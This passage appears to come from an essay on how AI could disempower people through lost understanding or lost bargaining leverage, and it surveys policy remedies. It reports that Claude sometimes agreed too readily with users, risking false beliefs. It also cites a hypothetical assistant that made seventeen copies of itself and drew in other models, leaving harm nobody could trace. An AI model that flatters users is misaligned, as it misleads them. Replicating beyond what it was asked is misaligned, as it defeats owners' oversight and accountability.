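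*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers pilots the best-established example. Automation left their manual flying skills largely intact but made them worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

People can lose a skill without losing understanding. A programmer who never learns a code library may still know whether her employer is treating her fairly. Losing a skill matters more for control when it makes people less able to notice that a system has gone wrong, as seems to have happened to both the programmers and the pilots.

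### Training for jobs that may not last

People may also stop learning a skill before AI can replace it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers have less reason to invest in skills they expect machines to take over. Suppose a course costs $60,000 and raises a person's pay by $10,000 a year. It is worth taking if the job will last twenty years but not if it will last five. If many people skip the course because they expect AI to take the job, employers run short of skilled workers and have more reason to buy AI, which makes that outcome more likely.

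Expecting to lose their work can cause people's understanding to decline while they still have jobs. This makes it harder to tell the causal patterns apart by their timing. An observer who saw understanding decline first might wrongly conclude that ignorance had started the process and would make people lose their leverage.

Employers must also decide how much to keep their existing workers practising. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this decision for a firm that needs people to take over when its AI fails but may lose them to another employer. Workers may not protect their own skills either. The same paper cites a study in which learners asked for too much help even though they understood how it would hurt them later. Workers may also not notice that they are losing skills. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that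 people's scores while using AI overstated how well they would do without it.

### The mechanics in the tobacco factories

People can lose leverage by losing understanding only if that understanding gave them leverage. The sociologist Michel Crozier found an example in France's state tobacco factories, which he began surveying in 1956. Rules covered almost everything, and seniority decided which production worker got which job. But no rule could determine when a machine would break down. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so the production workers depended on them. According to a case study from Université Paris-Saclay, each workshop had about a dozen of these mechanics, who had passed difficult trade tests to get the job.

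The mechanics deliberately kept themselves indispensable by explaining nothing to the production workers, relying on settings that only they knew, and removing the written maintenance instructions from the factories. The production workers resented this but could not risk a quarrel. Musselin (2024), in *Michel Crozier*, explains more generally that people who depend less on others can behave less predictably, and that others then have to bargain for their goodwill.

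The mechanics had power because only they knew how to repair the machines. If the managers had taught every production worker to do it, the workforce would have understood more, but the mechanics would have had less leverage. An AI system that could diagnose the faults would have weakened the mechanics in the same way, even if they had forgotten nothing. Crozier's case therefore only partly supports the third pattern, because people can lose this kind of leverage not only by understanding less but also when someone or something else comes to understand as much as they do.

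Software engineers who review AI-written code could lose their jobs because they stop understanding the code well enough or because the code stops needing their review. Suppose 2% of releases contain a fault that would cost the company $100,000, and each review costs $1,000. A reviewer who catches 80% of the faults saves the company an average of $1,600 per release, which is more than the review costs. If years of relying on AI reduce his success rate to 40%, he saves only $800, and the company would do better without him. Regular practice might have saved his job. But if AI improves until only 0.5% of releases contain such a fault, even a reviewer who caught every one would save only $500 per release, so practice would not make him worth employing.

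The skill experiments ended too soon to show whether people who had learned less became easier to replace. To test the third pattern properly, researchers would have to follow workers who use the same AI but practice their skills different amounts, and see who still has bargaining power years later.

### Distorted beliefs in conversations with AI

AI can also affect people's understanding outside work. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used AI to look for ones that could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to hand over important personal decisions.

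The most common of the three severe risks was a severe risk of false beliefs, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). It arose most often because Claude agreed too readily with what people already thought. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of conversations about software. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then told Claude they regretted it. Usually, though, the researchers could see only the risk and not what happened afterwards.

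They also studied conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Risky conversations became more common over that year, but this may be because the people giving ratings changed. Users rated the risky conversations more favourably than average, so a company that trained its AI to earn good ratings could make the problem worse.

The study provides evidence about comprehension but almost none about leverage. Under its definition, even a prisoner, or the man whose state cut his pension, could count as empowered if he saw his situation accurately and acted on his own values.

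These distortions could still weaken people's leverage if they affected how people judge their own bargaining position. For example, a nurse who believes her hospital could not survive a strike might ask an assistant whether she is right. If it simply agreed, she might overestimate her leverage, as the air traffic controllers did.

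## What each account says should be done

Some remedies for disempowerment help people understand the systems that govern them, and others give people something to withhold. For example, a truthful assistant could tell the nurse how much leverage she has over her hospital, but it couldn't give her any more. Kulveit and colleagues recommend both kinds of remedy, along with better measurement of how much influence people still have. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping disempowerment.

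### Keeping systems understandable

The obvious remedy on the comprehension account is to require laws and automated decisions to stay understandable. Kulveit and colleagues propose this for AI in law, public institutions and science, so that people can still navigate them without a machine's help.

European law already contains a version of this. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the credit agency had to explain which personal data it used and how, and that sending the customer a complicated formula would not be enough. The agency might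 do this by showing how different data would have changed the result.

A rule like this would help the nurse, who could point out the mistake if software turned down her housing claim because it had counted her overtime twice. The rule would not help the man whose state cut his pension.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still follow it. Researchers could count cross-references, or show people the rules and some sample cases and see how often they predict the outcome. If people answered 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly one decade and 55% the next, they would by then be doing little better than guessing. But a good score wouldn't prove that people had any influence, since a law that lets a minister end any pension at any time is also clear.

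Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. It could help experts check whether an AI adviser is being honest, and the public could then rely on those experts. Researchers can identify some of the concepts a model uses and trace parts of its computation, but they cannot yet fully explain why a large model made a particular decision. If the leverage account is right, even complete success would mostly help people who already have the power to change or replace the model.

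A bill in the US House of Representatives would require large employers and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Left and green members of Germany's parliament have pressed for workers' rights to information, explanation and human oversight when software manages them, according to Chueri and Törnberg's *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026). Reports of layoffs come too late for the people who have lost their jobs, but they might show workers elsewhere that they should bargain soon.

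People also need to know whose AI has harmed them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man whose AI assistant offers to speed up his home internet. When he accepts, it makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and identifiable people would own. It could act only by presenting a digital certificate, so anyone it harmed could trace the action to its owners. The proposal would help victims only where courts could make the owners pay.

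### Explanations without a veto, and a veto without explanations

Suppose a housing agency's software proposes one change a year to each tenant's payments. A good change is worth $1,000 to the tenant and a bad one costs her $2,000. The table shows her average yearly gain or loss if she makes the best use of whatever rights she has.

| Share of changes that are good | No rights | Full explanations, no veto | Veto, no explanations | Both |
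|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$200 | −$200 | $0 | $600 |
| 80% | $400 | $400 | $400 | $800 |

The tenant with explanations knows which changes will hurt her but has to accept them all. The tenant with a veto can't tell good changes from bad, so she has to accept or refuse them all. When 60% of changes are good, she does better to refuse them all, which saves her $200. When 80% are good, she should accept them all, and the veto doesn't help her until somebody explains the changes.

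A veto is more useful to a tenant than explanations, because she can use it to get them. Suppose the agency saves $500 whenever a tenant accepts a change. A tenant who knows only that 60% of changes are good will refuse them all, and the agency will save nothing. If it explained each change honestly, she would accept the good ones and it would save an average of $300 per change, so it should explain if doing so costs less than that. A tenant who has only explanations can't trade them for a veto. She can take them to a court, a newspaper or her member of parliament, but she then depends on their power.

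A veto's weakness is that it protects only existing arrangements. If the agency leaves her payment alone while rents rise by 5% a year, she has no change to veto, and after ten years the payment covers 61% as much of her rent as it did at the start.

Some laws and agreements combine the two rights. The EU's data protection law lets people contest many automated decisions and ask for a human to review them, and the Norwegian unions' technology agreements provided both information and a part in designing the systems. A stronger rule would make an agency keep paying a benefit until it had given reasons that the claimant could challenge, so the agency would lose money by being obscure. Measures like these address both ways of losing control, but they need a court or union strong enough to enforce them. The EU law also has broad exceptions, such as for decisions that another law authorises, and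 it lets people challenge a decision about themselves but not the policy behind it.

### Taxing the use of AI

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options that range from a levy on data centres' electricity to a tax on layoffs. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, and AI contributes little. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are unprofitable, but a tax on the use of AI could still raise money from them.

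Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, work out how such a tax could operate. AI companies measure and bill for the use of their models in tokens, which are small pieces of text, often parts of words. Under a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe ten cents to the government of the customer's country. Countries without AI companies would therefore benefit too, and companies could not avoid the tax by moving their computers abroad.

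Companies would have a reason to report too few tokens, so the cloud provider that runs the model would check their figures against its own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on typical use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model had generated its output. Irwin and colleagues say that only this last method would work at present, and that companies will resist it because it exposes their trade secrets. A business that ran a freely available model on its own chips could escape all three checks, so Irwin and colleagues want research into an international register of advanced chips.

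They prefer this to a tax on computation. If engineers halve the computation a model needs to write 1,000 tokens, that tax falls by half even though the model still replaces as much human work. But their own tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall if the company passed the saving on to customers.

A token tax would support workers' leverage if it made them more expensive to replace. For the worker whose job would need $30,000 of computing power a year, a 10% tax would raise that cost to $33,000, so she could earn up to $3,000 more before her employer preferred the machine. If the computing cost fell to $10,000, the tax would add only $1,000. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses buy for use in their own production, because they don't want to discourage investment, so an employer replacing its accountants would pay no token tax. Their version would therefore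 mostly raise money, and it would not help anyone understand the systems it taxed.

Powerful countries might also block the tax. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and Irwin and colleagues think countries could resist such pressure better as a group than alone. Irwin and colleagues also want governments to act while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. That makes sense on the leverage account, although a later government that needed its citizens less could repeal the tax.

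In the summer of 2026, three Democrats in the US House proposed taxing major AI companies on 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI, whichever raised more. Those rates would apply while unemployment was at or below 5% and would increase as it rose above that level. The money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care. The automatic increase is useful because people would not have to win a new political fight for higher rates after losing their jobs. Whether the new jobs gave people leverage would depend on who lost out if they stopped work. Parents would notice a strike by child care workers, but parents who had lost their own leverage might not be able to do much about it.

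### What automation could do to public budgets

European governments may need new taxes even if nobody becomes unemployed. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model the EU's economy with an average tax of 37% on labour income and 19.6% on capital income. At those rates, governments lose €17.40 in tax for every €100 that moves from wages to profits.

In their main scenario, machines take over tasks that make up another 5% of work in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. This moves about 4.5% of the economy's income from labour to capital and costs governments roughly

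0.045 × 0.174 ≈ 0.008

or 0.8% of that income. The economy grows by 12%, but people also want more health care and education as they get richer. If governments provide it without raising tax rates, their deficits grow by 0.87% of the economy's income.

| | Services grow with demand | Services stay frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Europeans own the new machines | Deficit rises by 0.87 points | Deficit falls by 1.54 points |
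| Foreigners own them and pay capital tax at home | Deficit rises by 2.9 points | Deficit rises by 2.9 points |
| Foreigners own them and pay capital tax in Europe | Deficit rises by 0.8 points | Deficit rises by 0.2 points |

The second row may matter most for Europe, because American companies own many of the leading AI systems. The third row shows how much governments could recover by taxing capital where businesses use it, which is the principle behind the token tax.

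These are scenarios, not forecasts. The model assumes that everyone who loses a job finds another, so it leaves out unemployment benefits and probably understates the strain. It also assumes that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If governments let them rise only with prices, governments would save about 2 points, more than enough to cover the 0.87-point increase. On the leverage account, this is a worrying way to balance the budget, because the people it would hurt include those with the least power to object.

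The other solution is to tax capital more, but a government that did so on a large enough scale could become a rentier state.

### A state that pays everyone

When people use the state to correct an economy that no longer serves them, they become more dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues call this problem a shifted burden. A government funded by AI revenue no longer depends on its citizens' taxes, and if they live on its payments, it also gains leverage over them.

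Suppose a woman earns $30,000 a year and gets $10,000 in benefits. If the government threatens to stop her benefits, she risks losing a quarter of her income. If she loses her job to AI and the government replaces her wage, the same threat puts all $40,000 at risk, and she might hesitate to join a protest.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two similar problems. A state that regulates AI-made media to protect people's culture also gains power over what people see. Giving voters more control over the state could make it easier for harmful cultural changes to determine what the state does.

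The objection is strong, but it doesn't show that governments should refuse to redistribute, since without the payments the woman would have no income at all. It affects how a government should pay her. If everyone automatically gets the same amount, without conditions, officials can't easily punish one protester. They could still cut everyone's payment, but that would anger the whole population and give people an obvious reason to act together.

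### Owning part of the machines

People could also receive AI profits as owners. Paolo Natali argues in The New Republic that retraining and compensation are only temporary relief, and that displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that would take half of the largest AI companies' shares for a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The proposal also includes dividend payments and money for housing, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

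The idea has support beyond the left. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey in which 69% of respondents supported making companies hand over half their stock. President Trump has also been exploring government stakes, according to Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*. None of this commits Congress to act. Critics such as the blogger Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, doubt that the model Norway uses for its oil would suit technology companies.

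Sanders values his proposed fund at $7 trillion, or roughly $20,000 per person. If it paid out 4% a year, each American would get about $800 annually, far less than a wage. The payment could grow a great deal if AI companies did.

Under the leverage account, it matters who would vote the shares. A government-controlled fund could make the shifted burden worse, since the state would own the companies as well as pay the citizens. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away, but millions of small shareholders have rarely controlled a company. Under the comprehension account, even an owner with a large stake could lose control if she couldn't tell what the company's AI was doing. Ownership would therefore work better with independent auditors and some way for small shareholders to vote together.

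### Reserved jobs and stronger votes

Governments could also keep people necessary by law. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI may do alone, and using taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human work. If officials had to approve every refusal of a benefit, they could halt the system by going on strike.

This leverage lasts only as long as the law does. If each human review costs $20 and an agency makes five million decisions a year, it could save $100 million a year by getting rid of the rule. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to evade such limits more as the limits become more expensive. They also fear that countries that accept the expense will fall behind those that don't, so they regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. If the comprehension account is right, reserving jobs for people may fail sooner, because officials who don't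 understand the decisions will approve whatever the software recommends.

The Intelligence Curse proposes to keep people useful by building different technology, such as tools that help them create economic value themselves. It says material abundance probably wouldn't be enough, since people with no power can't rely on an arrangement lasting. It also predicts that AI will replace workers before better methods of cooperation are ready. Technology that made people useful would give them more secure leverage than a legal quota, because employers would lose something by doing without them. But Restrepo's model suggests that if computing power became cheap enough, it could eventually replace people even when they have good tools.

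People can vote whether or not their work is needed. Kulveit and colleagues want democratic processes that are faster, more representative and harder to subvert. They also propose AI delegates to represent people's interests in negotiations too fast for humans to follow. A delegate could help a person understand the negotiations, but it would have little to bargain with unless that person did. Stronger voting rights would provide some leverage, as long as officials, police and soldiers (or the machines that replaced them) enforced the result. But if voters could no longer tell which policies served them, more elections might achieve very little.

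### Permits, land and electricity

AI companies may need fewer workers in the future, but they will still need somewhere to put their computers, which may give local people bargaining power. Suppose a site is worth $100 million to a company and its next-best site is worth $70 million. If the first town loses nothing by refusing, then under Nash's bargaining formula it gets half the difference, or $15 million. If the region's towns bargained together and reduced the value of the company's best alternative to $20 million, they could get $40 million between them.

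Many American states and towns now do the opposite and compete for data centres by offering tax exemptions. But interest in using this leverage has grown. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly according to the energy their data centres use. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) lists such an energy tax among several plans progressives were floating before the midterm elections.

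If a local council refuses a permit, the company can build abroad, or the national government can override the refusal. Councils may also struggle to judge what a permit is worth. Before deciding, they could use their leverage to understand the project better by asking for information about its power use and profits. The best time to do this is before construction, although a company that later needs more electricity may have to bargain again.

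### Rights that do not depend on usefulness

If norms can protect people who have no leverage, governments could write those norms into constitutions while citizens still have influence. In Germany, for example, parliament cannot remove the constitution's protection of human dignity, even by amendment. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this protection guarantees everyone a decent minimum income. Two years later it struck down the benefit rates for asylum seekers, which had not changed since 1993 although prices had risen by more than 30%. Asylum seekers could not vote, and many could not legally work.

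Making a right harder to repeal can make it much more likely to last. Suppose each new parliament has a 20% chance of containing a simple majority that wants to abolish a benefit, but only a 2% chance of containing the larger majority needed to change the constitution. Over ten parliaments, the benefit has an 11% chance of surviving if it is set by ordinary law and an 82% chance if it is written into the constitution.

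The calculation assumes that governments obey the constitution. Germany's Weimar constitution listed basic rights, but Hitler's government suspended several of them within a month of taking office. If the leverage account is right, constitutional rights will last only while somebody can make trouble for a government that ignores them. If the comprehension account is right, a government might keep the right to a minimum income in the constitution while its software underpaid people in ways that neither they nor the courts could detect. Even so, a constitutional right can help judges, soldiers and voters recognize when a government has violated it, which may make it easier for them to act together.

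### Remedies that work against each other

A-corps would make AI's actions easier to trace by letting companies without human managers hold property and make contracts. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, suggest restricting AI's ownership of assets. A government that adopted A-corps would gain a clear record of who owned what, but might also speed up the growth of businesses that need no workers.

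Interpretability involves a similar trade-off. If engineers can verify an AI's work directly, its owners need fewer human reviewers, and those reviewers lose leverage, much as the mechanics in the French tobacco factories would have if everyone had learned to repair the machines. Making AI understandable is still worthwhile, because a fault that nobody can find may harm far more people than the reviewers could help. But the reviewers' loss of leverage is a reason to give the public some control over how companies use the money they save on review.

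A register of advanced chips and detailed records of AI use would help governments enforce a token tax, but could also help them watch their citizens. The public would gain little understanding unless it could see the results too.

### What legislators talk about

Legislators have mostly discussed how to speed up the adoption of AI. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used a language model to find 5,317 that linked AI to work. The model also classified the responses each speaker wanted, and it mostly agreed with human coders. Of the responses it found, 55.2% concerned investment in AI and support for its use, 21.8% regulation or restriction, 20.6% training, and only 2.3% compensation for people who lose out.

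The radical left was the only group of parties that mainly favoured regulation. Greens were evenly divided, and social democrats leaned towards adoption. Radical-right parties, like conservatives and liberals, treated AI as an opportunity, although workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. Governing parties were somewhat keener on adoption than opposition parties.

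Few of the proposals dealt with either way of losing control. The largest topic within regulation was protection for copyright and creative work, at 36.1%. Platform work, human oversight and software that manages workers together made up only 13%. The compensation proposals were for income support or shorter working hours, and speakers rarely mentioned ways of sharing the gains from AI, such as robot taxes.

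Speeches are an imperfect guide to policy, and fewer than one in a hundred concerned AI and work. American voters seem more interested in taxing AI than these speeches suggest. Ramzanali cites a survey in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. The speeches end in April 2026, before the House token-tax bill and Sanders's plan for a public fund, so some politicians may have since moved closer to voters' views.
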